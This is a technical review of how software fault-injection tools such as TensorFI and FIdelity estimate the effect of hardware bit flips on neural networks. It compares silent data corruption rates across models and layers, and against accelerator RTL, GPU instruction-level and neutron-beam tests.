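Narayanan and colleagues ran the largest TensorFI campaigns, with about 1.55 million injections using TensorFI 1 and 1.3 million using TensorFI 2. They compared 11 models with TensorFI 1 and 10 with TensorFI 2, making 10,000 injections for each model and setting.

Narayanan and colleagues also tested a recurrent network, which processes its input in steps and passes an internal state from each step to the next. Its SDC rate was below 1% with one bit flip per run, but about 38% with one flip for each kind of operator. They suggest that a single fault leaves most of the internal states intact, so the network can still recover the right answer, whereas several faults corrupt those states too.

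The number of faults alone is unlikely to explain the increase. If each fault independently had a 1% chance of causing an SDC, it would take about 48 faults to reach 38%, and a small recurrent network is unlikely to contain 48 kinds of operator. The second setting also changes which operators receive faults. A recurrent network repeats the same few operators at every step, so a single random fault usually lands on one of those. With one fault per kind of operator, an operator that occurs only once receives a fault in every run. If one such operator is very sensitive, it could account for much of the 38%.

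Among the models tested with one bit flip per run, a steering model from comma.ai had the highest SDC rate. The model outputs a steering angle, so an error too small to change a classifier's answer can still count as an SDC.

### Random values do less harm than bit flips

Narayanan and colleagues generally found lower SDC rates when they replaced numbers with random values than when they flipped bits. They attribute this to random replacement changing the number less than a bit flip does.

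The rate of silent data corruption (SDC) can vary greatly with the type of fault injected. Flipping 10 to 100 bits in the weights of one layer gave VGG16 and SqueezeNet the highest SDC rates of all the models. Replacing weights with random values instead kept VGG16's rate below 10%, even with 100 replacements. Injecting 100 random values into VGG16's layer outputs caused almost no SDCs.

The two kinds of fault also have different effects on the images from a network that generates handwritten digits. As the number of faults grew, bit flips produced more pure black and white pixels, while random values also left many shades of grey.

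More flips caused SDCs more often, but not in proportion. In a simple neural network trained on MNIST, 10 flips in the weights caused an SDC in 8.8% of runs and 100 flips in 44.8%. If the flips had acted independently, 100 of them would have caused an SDC in about 60% of runs. One reason for the gap may be that the tool put all the flips of a run into one randomly chosen layer, and adding flips to an insensitive layer does little.

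### TensorFI+ and the effect of the dataset

AlexNet, an older image classifier, was among the most resilient models with TensorFI 1 and among the least resilient with TensorFI 2. Narayanan and colleagues attribute this to the data, because AlexNet classified the digits of MNIST in the first campaign and the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, a harder task, in the second. Their explanation is plausible, but the tool also changed between the campaigns, and the place of injection moved from operators to whole layers. Their small convolutional network is better evidence, because they tested it on both datasets with TensorFI 2 and found a considerable difference in the SDC rate for weight faults.

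The results of Laskar and colleagues can be compared more directly, because all 3,000 injections for each combination of model and dataset were single bit flips in layer outputs. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of photographs, CIFAR-100 has 100, and GTSRB has 43 kinds of German traffic sign. The intervals below follow from the standard formula.

| Model | Dataset | SDC rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
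| VGG16 | ImageNet | 3.53% | 2.87% to 4.19% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 1.43% | 1.01% to 1.85% |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 0.53% | 0.27% to 0.79% |
| VGG16 | CIFAR-100 | 1.03% | 0.67% to 1.39% |
| ResNet50 | CIFAR-100 | 1.27% | 0.87% to 1.67% |
| VGG16 | GTSRB | 0.80% | 0.48% to 1.12% |
| ResNet50 | GTSRB | 0.97% | 0.62% to 1.32% |

For VGG16 on ImageNet, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.0353 × 0.9647/3,000), or ±0.66 percentage points. The three ImageNet intervals do not overlap, so under this fault model VGG16 is more fragile than ResNet50, and ResNet50 is more fragile than MobileNetV2. MobileNetV2's rate is based on only about 16 silent data corruptions (SDCs), but its Wilson interval, 0.33% to 0.86%, supports the same conclusion.

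On the other two datasets, VGG16 has a slightly lower rate than ResNet50, but this reversal may be chance. On CIFAR-100 the difference is 0.24 points, with a margin of error of about 0.54 points, and it would take roughly 15,000 injections in each model to establish a difference that small. Still, VGG16's disadvantage on ImageNet doesn't carry over to the other datasets. VGG16's weights also differ between datasets, because Laskar and colleagues used pretrained models for ImageNet and trained the others themselves.

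Across all 30 combinations, the rates lie between 0.53% and 3.60%. This is roughly what we would expect if most of the damage came from flips in the highest exponent bit, which a random flip hits 1 time in 32, or 3.1%. Not all of those flips do damage, because some hit a zero or a number that is already large, and the model tolerates others.

### Why additions mattered more than multiplications

Beyer and colleagues used InjectTF to flip bits in the outputs of additions, subtractions and multiplications in a traffic-sign classifier. They tested each operator separately and repeated each setting 100 times. Faults in additions reduced accuracy most, although multiplications had seemed likelier to do serious damage and the network contains more of them. Faults in subtractions reduced accuracy least.

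The explanation lies in the network's activation function, PReLU. It leaves positive numbers unchanged, as ReLU does, but multiplies negative ones by a learned factor α instead of setting them to zero. The programmer had built it from simpler operators:

PReLU(x) = ReLU(x) + α × (x − |x|) × 0.5

When x is positive, the subtraction gives zero, so the second term is zero. When x is negative, ReLU gives zero and the second term equals αx. Beyer and colleagues point out that the addition determines the whole layer's output because it combines the two terms.

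A numerical example shows how much this matters. Take x = 0.8 and α = 0.25, and flip bit 30 in the output of one operator at a time:

| Operator with the fault | Its output changes | PReLU returns |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.8 |
| Subtraction | From 0 to 2 | 1.05 |
| Last multiplication | From 0 to 2 | 2.8 |
| Addition | From 0.8 to 2.7 × 10³⁸ | 2.7 × 10³⁸ |

For positive inputs, the subtraction and the multiplications produce zeros, which a bit flip can turn into 2 at most. The two multiplications then shrink an error in the subtraction further. This matches the order that Beyer and colleagues measured. For negative inputs, the second term isn't zero, so a flip there can do more damage, but the result is often a large negative number that a max-pooling layer would discard.

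The finding therefore applies to this way of writing PReLU, not to addition in general. In the small convolutional network that Chen and colleagues tested with TensorFI 1, addition was among the more resilient operators, and faults in convolution, ReLU and max pooling caused more SDCs. Replacing the formula with a single ready-made PReLU operator would remove these additions from the graph without changing what the model computes.

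### Are the first or the last layers more sensitive?

Chen and colleagues also grouped the operators of their convolutional network by layer, with one bit flip per run:

| Layer | Average SDC rate |
|---|---|
| First convolution | 31.0% |
| Second convolution | 22.8% |
| Fully connected | 14.3% |
| Output | 5.0% |

The proposed explanation for the decline is how far an error travels through the network. One wrong value entering a 3×3 convolution can affect nine positions in each output channel, and the next convolution spreads the error further. An error in the output layer has no later layers to spread through.

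Beyer and colleagues found the opposite in their own small traffic-sign classifier, where the last layer was the most critical. The two results are probably compatible, because the injections hit different points. The traffic-sign classifier's last layer ends in softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities between 0 and 1. If bit 30 flips in the probability of any losing class, that class usually becomes the prediction. Chen and colleagues injected only into the addition and matrix multiplication of their output layer. They had found that faults in softmax and two other operators at the end of the program, ArgMax and Equal, caused the most SDCs, with rates of nearly 100% for ArgMax and Equal, and they left all three out of their other experiments. ArgMax picks the class with the highest score. Equal probably compares that class with the correct label, in which case a fault there changes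 whether the answer is marked correct but not the answer itself.

Beyer and colleagues found that the early layers were more critical in two larger networks, VGG16 and VGG19, especially the first max-pooling layers. Rahman, Laskar and Li used an extended version of TensorFI in *Investigating the impact of transient hardware faults on deep learning neural network inference*, and recommend protecting the first and last layers, as well as the high-order bits. An engineer who can protect only a few layers would benefit from testing both ends of the network, including the softmax.

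### How the ranking of models changes

The summaries by Narayanan and colleagues name a different winner or loser for almost every setting:

| Tool and target | Fault | Most resilient | Least resilient |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFI 1, operator outputs | One flip per run | Recurrent network | Steering model |
| TensorFI 1, operator outputs | One flip per kind of operator | AlexNet | ResNet-18 |
| TensorFI 1, operator outputs | Random values at various error rates | SqueezeNet | Steering model |
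| TensorFI 2, weights | One flip in the whole model | Simple neural network | SqueezeNet |
| TensorFI 2, weights | One flip in every layer | Fully connected network | ResNet-50 |
| TensorFI 2, weights | 10 to 100 random values in one layer | Simple neural network | Recurrent network |
| TensorFI 2, layer outputs | One flip in the whole model | Simple neural network | SqueezeNet |
| TensorFI 2, layer outputs | 10 to 100 random values | Small convolutional network (MNIST) | Recurrent network |

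The first row is not quite certain, because another passage in the same paper ranks AlexNet first in that setting. SqueezeNet ranks first or last depending on whether the fault is a random value or a bit flip. ResNet-50 ranks last when every layer receives a flip, but when all the flips are in the weights of one random layer, it does better than VGG16 and SqueezeNet, which have far fewer layers.

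Greco and colleagues saw a similar reversal between types of fault. Across all 18 versions of their model, adding random noise to weights generally caused higher SDC rates than setting them to zero, but in the smallest version, setting weights to zero did more harm.

### What the error bars leave out

A 95% interval accounts for sampling error within the fault population that the experimenter defined, but not for the possibility that real faults belong to a different one. Increasing the number of injections from 3,000 to three million would narrow the margin for VGG16 on ImageNet from 0.66 to about 0.02 percentage points, but the result would still be the SDC rate for single bit flips in randomly chosen layers.

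Single flips are not as accurate as multiple flips for every model and chip, although Laskar and colleagues defend their use by citing studies that found them so. In a neutron beam, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues measured a misdetection rate for the object detector YOLOv3 that was 8.66 times the rate they obtained by injecting single flips. No sampling interval in the TensorFI papers would cover an error of that size. Bires and colleagues state that they use single flips to define a population they can check exhaustively, and that they do not assess how realistic those flips are.

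### Which results remain useful

Comparisons within one model are more reliable than absolute rates. The gap between 31.0% and 5.0% in Chen and colleagues' network is much too large to be sampling error. An engineer can use it to decide where to look first, provided the report specifies the fault model, which here is one random bit flip in the output of an operator, with softmax excluded. If the same layers are also sensitive to other types of fault, the case for protecting them is stronger.

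The tools can also show which inputs are vulnerable. Narayanan and colleagues took 30 correctly classified images of each of the 43 kinds of traffic sign and flipped bits in the output of the first convolution. With 10 flips, the model still recognised about 25 of the 30 images for almost every kind of sign. With 100 flips, it recognised the distinctive "priority road" sign 29% of the time and the most vulnerable sign only 9%. Nearly all the test images of that most vulnerable sign were dark, low in contrast or blurry. Better training images might reduce this vulnerability, whatever the exact form of the hardware fault.

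Designers can compare versions of a model in the same way. Chen and colleagues built 36 versions of a simple network and found that the SDC rate fell as they added neurons, because the extra neurons were redundant, while the accuracy hardly changed. They also reported that three layers were better than two or four, and advised against using more than three. In the later paper, Narayanan and colleagues withdrew that advice because they could not tell whether the pattern was a statistical anomaly.

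Comparisons between protection methods need more caution, because a method that works well against the injected faults may work poorly against others. Esposito and colleagues found that the ranking of software protections changed completely when they injected permanent faults into machine instructions instead of the model's values.

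## Which effects of accelerator faults can these tools reproduce?

TensorFI 1 and 2 can corrupt only stored weights and the outputs of operators or layers. An accelerator, a chip built to run neural networks, moves these values through many registers that TensorFlow doesn't expose, and it may use the same value thousands of times. Depending on the register, one flipped bit can corrupt a single output value, 16 values or most of a layer's output. TensorFI can reproduce some of these patterns well but cannot reproduce others.

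### How this line of work began

In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) ran some of the first experiments on how soft errors travel from an accelerator's circuits to a network's output. In their 2025 retrospective, *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, they recall that people had thought neural networks largely immune to such errors because networks tolerate small disturbances.

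They adapted Tiny-CNN, an open-source neural network simulator written in C++, because they had no access to the RTL of any accelerator. They matched each line of its code to the hardware component that would do that work, so corrupting a value at a particular line represented a bit flip in that component. They made 3,000 injections per latch (a small storage element), one per run, in four image classifiers.

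In AlexNet, the number format strongly affected how often faults in the arithmetic units changed the top-ranked class. The rate was 0.38% with 32-bit floating-point numbers and 7.19% with a 32-bit fixed-point format that reserves 21 bits for the integer part. That fixed-point format can represent numbers far larger than the network needs, so a flip in a high bit produces a very large error. With only five integer bits, the rate was about 0.03%.

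Li and colleagues also separated faults in the arithmetic units, where the chip reads a wrong value once, from faults in buffers, where it may read a wrong value many times. They studied buffers in Eyeriss, a published accelerator design, which they scaled to a newer manufacturing process. The scaled version has 1,344 processing units, each with a 3.52 KB buffer for weights, for a total of about 37 megabits. They assumed 20.49 bit flips per megabit in a billion hours, or about 760 across all these buffers. If only 1% of the flips caused silent data corruption, the buffers would contribute 7.6 FIT (failures per billion hours), most of the 10 FIT that the automotive limit allows for the entire chip. They calculated 0.02 FIT for the arithmetic units when AlexNet runs with 32-bit floating-point numbers.

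The retrospective also collects later results, in which between 0.09% and 1.6% of low-level errors reached the output of the networks for which it gives a figure, although the studies used different fault models and number formats. It names TensorFI among the tools that grew out of the 2017 work, and Guanpeng Li and Karthik Pattabiraman are authors on both projects. TensorFI made this kind of experiment possible for almost any TensorFlow model, but unlike the 2017 work, it does not link a line of code to a piece of hardware. In their slides on TensorFI 1, Chen and colleagues describe its injections as emulating faults in the processor's datapath, the part that carries and computes the data. They exclude operators that deal only with a tensor's shape.

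### What a flipped bit does at each stage

The NVDLA accelerator is a good example because NVIDIA has published its full design. NVDLA's *Unit Description* divides a convolution into five stages, followed by a separate output processor. Suppose a layer has 64 input channels and 64 kernels, each covering a 3×3 patch of the image. A kernel is the set of weights that produces one output channel. If each output channel measures 56 by 56, the layer produces about 200,000 output values.

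The chip first copies inputs and weights from memory into an on-chip buffer. If a bit flips in a register along this path, the buffer receives one wrong value, which corrupts every calculation that uses it. A wrong weight affects all 3,136 values in its kernel's output channel. A wrong input affects every output whose 3×3 patch includes it, which is nine positions in each of 64 channels, or 576 values.

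When a bit flips in a value already in the buffer, the error affects only the calculations still to come. *A Dataflow-Aware Fault Resilience Analysis Framework for Deep Neural Network Accelerators* describes how to work out the affected outputs from the order in which the accelerator runs its loops. In a preliminary test on AlexNet, errors present in main memory before the layer started reduced accuracy by up to six times as much as errors in buffers or registers. A larger effect makes sense, because an error that is present from the start reaches more outputs. However, the test used only 100 images and always flipped the same bit, so the factor of six may not hold elsewhere.

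Next, a sequence controller takes values from the buffer and distributes them to 16 multiply-accumulate cells. In 16-bit mode, each cell has 64 multipliers and holds weights from a different kernel, while all 16 cells receive the same 64 inputs. A bit flip in an input register feeding the cells therefore corrupts 16 values, all at the same position but in 16 consecutive channels. In 8-bit mode, the cells work on 32 kernels at once, so one wrong input would corrupt 32 values. A cell normally keeps its weights for 16 to 32 cycles while new inputs arrive, so a wrong weight can corrupt up to that many values in a single channel.

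Each cell adds its 64 products into a partial sum. In this example, every output needs nine partial sums, one for each position in the 3×3 patch, and an accumulator adds them up. A bit flip in the accumulator corrupts only one output, because each running total belongs to one output. But the result can differ from the correct value in more than one bit. Suppose the running total is 5 and the bit worth 8 flips, making it 13. If the remaining partial sums add 3, the accumulator ends with 16 instead of 8. In binary, 10000 and 01000 differ in two bits, so no single flip in the finished output could have produced this error.

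The output processor then adds the bias, applies a function such as ReLU and sends the results to memory or to a pooling unit. It treats each value separately, so a flip in one of its data registers usually corrupts only one output. But if a layer uses the same bias for all its outputs, NVDLA keeps that bias in a register, and a flip there would shift every output still to be processed.

All these stages also have registers that store addresses, counters, kernel sizes and number formats instead of the network's data. The CPU sets many of these values before a layer starts. With a wrong address, the chip may multiply the right inputs by the wrong weights. With a wrong counter, one stage may wait for data that another stage never sends, and the chip hangs.

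### Reuse factor analysis

*FIdelity* (He, Balaprakash and Li, 2020) presents a systematic way to predict these patterns. The method works out which outputs a flipped register bit can corrupt, then reproduces the corruption in TensorFlow. It needs the accelerator's block diagram and its schedule, which determines what each unit computes in each cycle, but not the RTL.

The method relies on two features of accelerators. First, a bit flip during one layer can affect the final answer only by making some of that layer's outputs wrong, so the rest of the network can run as ordinary software. Second, the datapath registers contain only inputs, weights, biases, partial sums and outputs, which all exist in the software, so a flip in any of these values has an exact equivalent in TensorFlow.

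The reuse factor of a register is the largest number of output values that one flip in it can spoil. To find it, an engineer takes these steps:

1. Identify what the register holds (a weight, for example) and at which stage.
2. Find the maximum number of cycles for which it holds the same value.
3. For each of those cycles, list the multipliers or adders that use the value.
4. For each multiplier or adder, find how many cycles it uses the value and which outputs it works on during that time.
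5. Collect these outputs and note the cycle in which the register supplied the value for each. The number of different outputs is the reuse factor.

To simulate a flip at a random moment, FIdelity picks one of the cycles from step 2 and keeps only the outputs from that cycle onwards.

A register might hold a weight for 16 cycles and feed one multiplier, which uses the weight for a different output in each cycle. The reuse factor is then 16. If one of the weight's bits flips after five cycles, the first five outputs have used the correct weight and the other 11 use the wrong one. If the flip is equally likely to come before any of the 16 uses, it affects 8.5 outputs on average.

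A flip in a different register can have a very different effect:

| Register with the flipped bit | Outputs spoiled |
|---|---|
| The register that passes the weight on to the holding register | All 16 |
| The holding register, before the first use | All 16 |
| The holding register, after five uses | 11 |
| An output register | 1 |

FIdelity then recalculates the affected outputs with the wrong value. If the flip changes the weight from 0.5 to 1, each of the 11 outputs is wrong by 0.5 times the input that the multiplier used for it. Inputs of 0.2, 0 and 0.6 give errors of 0.1, 0 and 0.3. The errors are therefore related to one another and depend on the image. Flipping a random bit in each of the 11 outputs would give quite different errors.

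The pattern of wrong output values also depends on the accelerator. In a design like Eyeriss, the multiply-accumulate units pass each weight to their neighbours, which compute other rows of the output. A wrong weight therefore corrupts values in consecutive rows of one column, whereas in NVDLA it corrupts consecutive values in one row.

### Control registers and the failure rate

Control registers have no direct equivalent in TensorFlow, so He and colleagues divide them into two groups. A local control register, such as the bit that marks a multiplier's result as valid, is tied to particular datapath registers. If that bit flips to "not valid", the chip discards a correct result and uses the multiplier's next one. If it flips to "valid", the chip accepts an intermediate value as the result. FIdelity uses the reuse factor of the associated datapath registers to find the affected outputs, and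 replaces them with random values because it can't predict the actual faulty values.

A bit flip in a global control register affects most or all of a layer. These registers hold values such as kernel sizes, memory addresses and the counters that step through the buffer. FIdelity doesn't simulate the effect of such a flip and counts it as a system failure if the register is in use. He and colleagues justify this with their experiments, in which the network gave a correct final answer only about 15% of the time when about 10% of a layer's outputs were wrong.

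For NVDLA, the analysis gives the following breakdown for convolutions:

| What the register holds | Share of registers | Outputs that a flip can spoil |
|---|---|---|
| An input or weight on its way into the buffer | 7.3% | All that use the value |
| An input after the buffer | 16.2% | 16 |
| A weight after the buffer | 21.6% | Up to 16 |
| A partial sum or output | 37.9% | 1 |
| Local control | 5.7% | 1 |
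| Global control | 11.3% | Most or all of the layer |

To calculate a failure rate, FIdelity multiplies each group's share of the registers by the probability that the group's registers are in use and the probability that a bit flip there causes a failure. It adds up these products for each layer of the network, averages the sums across layers, weighted by each layer's running time, and multiplies the average by the raw fault rate of all the registers.

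In this calculation, a small group of registers can contribute much of the failure rate. Suppose every register is in use half the time, and that during use, 2% of flips in partial sums and outputs cause a failure, while every flip in global control does. Then 0.379 × 0.5 × 0.02, or about 0.4%, of all register flips would cause failures through partial sums and outputs. For global control, the figure would be 0.113 × 0.5 × 1, or almost 6%, which is about 15 times as much from less than a third as many registers. These probabilities are invented, but He and colleagues did find that global control contributed the largest part of NVDLA's failure rate.

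In NVDLA, control registers make up 17% of all registers. This contradicts an assumption in earlier work by Li and colleagues, who left out control logic because they assumed the host processor does most of an accelerator's scheduling.

### How well FIdelity matches the circuit

To test the predictions, He et al. injected 60,000 faults into an RTL simulation of NVDLA, 10,000 in each of six layers from five networks. The faults had an effect in 10,028 cases, producing wrong output values in 9,956 and making the simulation time out in 72. The team then injected the equivalent faults in a modified version of TensorFlow and compared the results by hand.

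| Register type | Cases with an effect | Agreement with RTL |
|---|---|---|
| Datapath | 8,262 | Same wrong outputs, with the same wrong values |
| Local control | 138 | Same wrong output, but a different value |
| Global control | 1,628 | Not compared value by value |

Subtracting the other two groups leaves 1,628 global control cases. For these, the team instead ran the rest of the network in software to check the assumption that a flip in a global control register always causes a failure. About 9.5% of the injected faults were harmless, so the assumption slightly understates NVDLA's reliability.

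The datapath result is strong evidence, because the method predicted the exact numbers in thousands of cases. The evidence for local control is weaker. He and colleagues expect random values to give similar results on average, but 138 cases with different values don't establish that. The validation also covers only one accelerator. *A Dataflow-Aware Fault Resilience Analysis Framework for Deep Neural Network Accelerators* derives exactly the same error patterns for NVDLA, but it compares them with FIdelity's published patterns, not with a new hardware simulation.

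With the validated fault models, He and colleagues ran 46 million injections in TensorFlow on three image classifiers, the object detector Yolo and a Transformer that translates text. A statistically adequate campaign in RTL would have taken more than 100 million CPU hours, and FIdelity was over 10,000 times faster.

The team calculated a failure rate of 9.5 FIT for Yolo, counting a change of more than 10% in the detection score as a failure. NVDLA's registers would occupy about 2% of a self-driving car's chipset, so the team allotted them 2% of the 10 FIT limit, or 0.2 FIT. The result depends on an assumed raw fault rate, but Yolo would meet the 0.2 FIT limit only if that assumed rate were almost 50 times too high. The failure rate for the three image classifiers stayed above 0.2 FIT even when the team assumed that global control registers never fail.

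A simpler method that flips single bits in values visible to software, much as TensorFI does, underestimated the failure rate by up to 25 times compared with FIdelity. Much of that gap probably comes from global control faults, because a flip in a single value cannot represent them.

FIdelity models only bit flips that last one cycle and affect one register, though several bits of that register may flip together. This excludes permanent faults and events that hit several registers at once. He et al. include sudden voltage drops among the causes they model, but a voltage drop could plausibly disturb many registers. The main study also leaves out memory faults, although the reuse analysis can treat a wrong memory word like a wrong value on its way into the buffer. FIdelity counts every active global control fault as a failure, so its results don't show whether the chip would hang or return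 a wrong answer.

### What TensorFI can and cannot express

The table below shows which of these hardware effects each of the two tools can reproduce. "With an extension" means a programmer would have to add code, and usually some information about the chip.

| Hardware fault | Effect on tensors | TensorFI 1 | TensorFI 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped bit in a stored weight | One wrong weight, which affects all outputs that use it | With an extension | As shipped |
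| Flipped bit in an input on its way into the buffer | One wrong input, which affects all outputs that use it | As shipped, through the previous operator's output | As shipped, through the previous layer's output |
| Flipped bit in an output register | One wrong output | As shipped | As shipped |
| Flipped bit in an input or weight register near the multipliers | A group of wrong outputs with related errors | With an extension | With an extension |
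| Flipped bit in a partial sum | One wrong output, which may differ in several bits | With an extension | With an extension |
| Stuck bit in a multiplier or accumulator | Wrong values at regular positions in every layer | With an extension | With an extension |
| Wrong address or layer setting | Much of the layer wrong, misplaced or missing | Not at all | Not at all |
| Hang | No output | Not at all | Not at all |

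The table suggests that TensorFI as shipped can represent flips in at most about 51% of NVDLA's registers. This share covers the registers for values on their way into the buffer, partial sums, outputs and local control. The true figure is lower because it should exclude partial sums, which He and colleagues do not list separately. Another 38% of the registers hold inputs or weights after the buffer, and representing flips in them would require an extension to TensorFI. The remaining 11% are the global control registers. These percentages are shares of registers, and the global control registers cause far more than 11% of the failures.

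TensorFI 2 reproduces a flipped weight in memory well, because both the injected error and the real one persist from one prediction to the next. If the bit flips while the weight is moving into the buffer, the error lasts only until the chip fetches the weight again, so the user should restore the correct weight after one prediction. In 8-bit models, jonGuti13's version of TensorFI 2 can corrupt the 32-bit biases as well as the weights.

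A wrong input to a layer is equivalent to a wrong output from the previous layer if only one layer reads that output. In a ResNet, two branches may read the same tensor. A fetch error would affect just one branch, but TensorFI would corrupt the value for both.

**Groups of wrong outputs.** TensorFI 2 can change several numbers in a layer's output, but it picks them at random and corrupts each one separately. To reproduce the example with 11 wrong outputs, an extension could compute the layer twice, once with the correct weight and once with the flipped one, then copy the 11 affected values from the second result into the first and run the rest of the network. *A Dataflow-Aware Fault Resilience Analysis Framework for Deep Neural Network Accelerators* uses this approach in PyTorch, another machine-learning library. The extension would also need the positions of the 11 values, which depend on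 the accelerator's schedule.

It isn't clear how much these groups change the SDC rate. Li and colleagues concluded that the size of an error matters more than the number of values it reaches. In AlexNet with 16-bit floating-point numbers, 80% of the wrong values that led to an SDC were outside the layer's normal range, compared with 9.67% of the harmless ones. He and colleagues found that when a fault changed one output by more than 100, the final answer was wrong in over 45% of cases, compared with under 4% for smaller errors. A single wrong value of the right size may therefore be an adequate substitute for a group in some models, but users would have to test this on their own model.

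Neither version of TensorFI can access the partial sums in a convolution, because TensorFlow normally computes the convolution as a single operator. An extension could recalculate one output step by step, flip a bit in the running total and finish the sum. It would have to add the products in the same order as the chip, because the order determines the running total when the bit flips. Like a flip in a partial sum, TensorFI's random replacement can change several bits of the output, but the size of the resulting error doesn't depend on the partial sum.

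TensorFI 2 is probably the easier starting point for any of these changes. TensorFI 1 copies every operator in the graph, and Beyer and colleagues note that this can cause errors when a model contains an operator the tool doesn't support.

**Permanent faults.** TensorFI 2 would need an extension to reproduce a permanent fault in an accelerator. Suppose one of NVDLA's 16 cells has an output bit stuck at 1. In 16-bit mode, each cell works on one kernel out of every group of 16, so the faulty cell would corrupt values in four output channels of a layer with 64 kernels, and in a sixteenth of the channels in later layers of that kind. The damage would vary with the data, because the stuck bit changes only values in which it should be 0. TensorFI 2 can inject faults into every layer during one run, but it chooses the positions independently and flips bits instead of fixing them at one value. The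 extension would have to map each calculation to the cell that performs it.

Chen and colleagues justify limiting TensorFI 1 to transient faults by citing evidence that faults in mature software are often transient. The argument is reasonable for a tool that also emulates software faults, but it doesn't show that permanent hardware faults are unimportant.

**Control faults and hangs.** Both tools rely on the assumption that the model's structure remains intact, which a wrong address or layer setting can violate. A user could set a whole output to zero or fill it with random numbers, but this imitates such faults poorly. With a wrong address, for example, the chip might read another kernel's weights and produce results that look normal. A programmer could write code to reproduce one particular error of this kind, but only after finding out from the hardware what the error looks like.

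Control faults should be included because they usually corrupt the results rather than crash the chip. In the RTL tests by He and colleagues, 1,556 of the 1,628 global control faults that had an effect produced wrong numbers, and the other 72 led to a time-out. TensorFI has no setting that would reproduce these wrong numbers, and it cannot represent the time-outs because it always returns an output.

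## How far do software results differ from tests closer to the hardware?

Application-level injection and lower-level tests differ most on crashes, which application-level tools don't reproduce. The two methods also differ on how often a fault silently changes the answer, in one case by a factor of nearly nine, although the software estimate is sometimes higher. Rankings of models and protection methods can change too, but the evidence for this is weaker.

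None of the main comparisons used TensorFI. One used PyTorchFI, a similar injector for PyTorch, another used a custom injector for TensorFlow, and a third used Ares, which works with Keras. The neutron-beam study compared the effects of the beam with those of faults injected into machine instructions. These comparisons therefore test the general method of changing values in software, not TensorFI's own code.

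### How the lower-level tests insert faults

Many GPU experiments use NVBitFI, which adds code to a program's machine instructions. The added code changes the result of a chosen instruction, and the GPU continues with the wrong value. *Reliability Assessment of Neural Networks in GPUs* (2022) lists four transient errors that the tool can insert: one flipped bit, two adjacent flipped bits, a random value, or zero. For permanent faults, a simple mode flips a random bit in every result of one type of instruction. NVBitFI can corrupt memory addresses and loop counters as well as the model's numbers.

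Esposito and colleagues adapted NVBitFI to hold one bit at 0 or 1, either in a register or at the input or output of a functional unit (a circuit that does arithmetic). Each fault affected one thread on one of the GPU's multiprocessors. They did 10,496 runs with register faults and 1,536 with functional-unit faults. At the application level, they used PyTorchFI to corrupt weights and layer outputs. They tested three image classifiers (LeNet-5, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-18), each without protection and with three software protections that limit how large a layer's outputs can become.

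Buccellato, De Sio and colleagues (2025), in *On-Hardware Resilience Analysis of DPU-Accelerated CNNs on FPGA-Based Systems*, tested the DPU, AMD's neural-network accelerator for FPGAs. An FPGA stores the design of its circuit as bits in a configuration memory, so a flipped bit there changes the circuit. For example, a lookup table acts as a logic gate by storing the gate's output for every combination of inputs. A table that stores 0, 0, 0, 1 for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 is an AND gate. If the second bit flips, the table stores 0, 1, 0, 1 and passes on its second input. Other configuration bits connect wires, and a flip there can break a connection. The circuit stays wrong until something rewrites the memory, usually at the next start-up, so a brief particle strike acts like a permanent fault.

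The team flipped 5,000 configuration bits, one at a time, and ran the same 14 image classifiers on the altered circuits. Their TensorFlow injector either flipped one bit of a weight or forced one bit position in a layer's output to 1. They injected 5,000 faults of each kind per network. Every fault, in hardware or software, stayed in place for the same 500 images.

### Crashes and stalls

In the experiments by Esposito and colleagues, application-level faults never caused a crash, but register faults crashed MobileNetV2 in up to 47.5% of cases, mainly through illegal memory accesses. Two of the protections also raised ResNet-18's crash rate, by about 10 and 11 percentage points, which application-level injection would have missed. On the DPU, most configuration faults had no effect. Only 1.12% halted or crashed the device, which was 8% of those that had an effect.

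In neutron-beam tests, Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues found that crashes and hangs were more common than silent data corruptions (SDCs) in every configuration they tested. Faster R-CNN and ResNet crashed or hung up to five times as often as the YOLO object detector. They attribute the difference to more frequent synchronisation between the GPU and the CPU. Error-correcting memory increased the rate of crashes and hangs by up to 30%, because it raises an exception when it detects two flipped bits that it can't repair.

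Language models show a similar pattern. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended NVBitFI and tested six models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters. On average, a single bit flip caused a crash or a changed output in 21.7% of runs, and eight flips did so in 85.6%. In a separate campaign with 3,000 single-flip runs per model, they found 200 silent data corruptions (SDCs). If that count covers all six models, the SDC rate was about 1.1%, and crashes outnumbered SDCs by nearly 20 to 1.

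The position of the flipped bit affected crashes much less than SDCs. Flips in bit 30, the highest exponent bit, caused SDCs in up to 24.2% of runs, while flips in the low-order bits caused them in less than 1%. But the low-order flips crashed the program in about 17% of runs, probably because even a small error can make an address invalid. If low-order flips appear harmless in an application-level campaign, that result therefore applies only to errors in the model's numerical values.

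Application-level tools could imitate most of the silent data corruptions (SDCs) in this study. Chai and colleagues traced 89% of them to wrong numbers, such as a value of about 0.2 that became 6.8 × 10³⁷. The other 11% came from wrong addresses. In one case, the program wrote a correct result to the wrong place in memory.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues looked only for stalls and unreadable output in the network that filters data for the Belle II experiment, so their study gives no SDC rate to compare with software results. They injected 1,442,840 bit flips into an RTL simulation. Almost every run of the full design failed, but they injected flips far faster than radiation would. With monitors between the stages of the circuit, the average time to failure was 44.1 microseconds, during which about 24 flips occurred. Very roughly, one flip in 24 caused a stall or unreadable output. With the existing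 checks instead, most of which detect a failure only once it reaches the output, the average time was 110.4 microseconds.

About 45% of the signals in the Belle II design lie outside the neural network, in circuits that prepare its input, process its output and transmit the result. A TensorFlow model of the network would contain none of these circuits. Injecting faults only into the transmitting circuit, at a rate proportional to its size, produced unreadable output in 67% of runs.

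### How often a fault changes the answer

Esposito and colleagues report that critical SDCs, which change the predicted class, made up no more than 10% of outcomes at the application level but up to 31% at the instruction level. Among the unprotected models, critical SDCs were up to three times as common at the instruction level for MobileNetV2, almost twice as common for LeNet-5, and about equally common at both levels for ResNet-18.

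These percentages don't compare the two levels fairly. Each application-level fault corrupted only one weight, although the model may use that weight many times. A stuck bit in a functional unit can corrupt many different results in the affected thread. The higher SDC share could therefore come from the larger number of errors rather than the level at which the team injected the faults.

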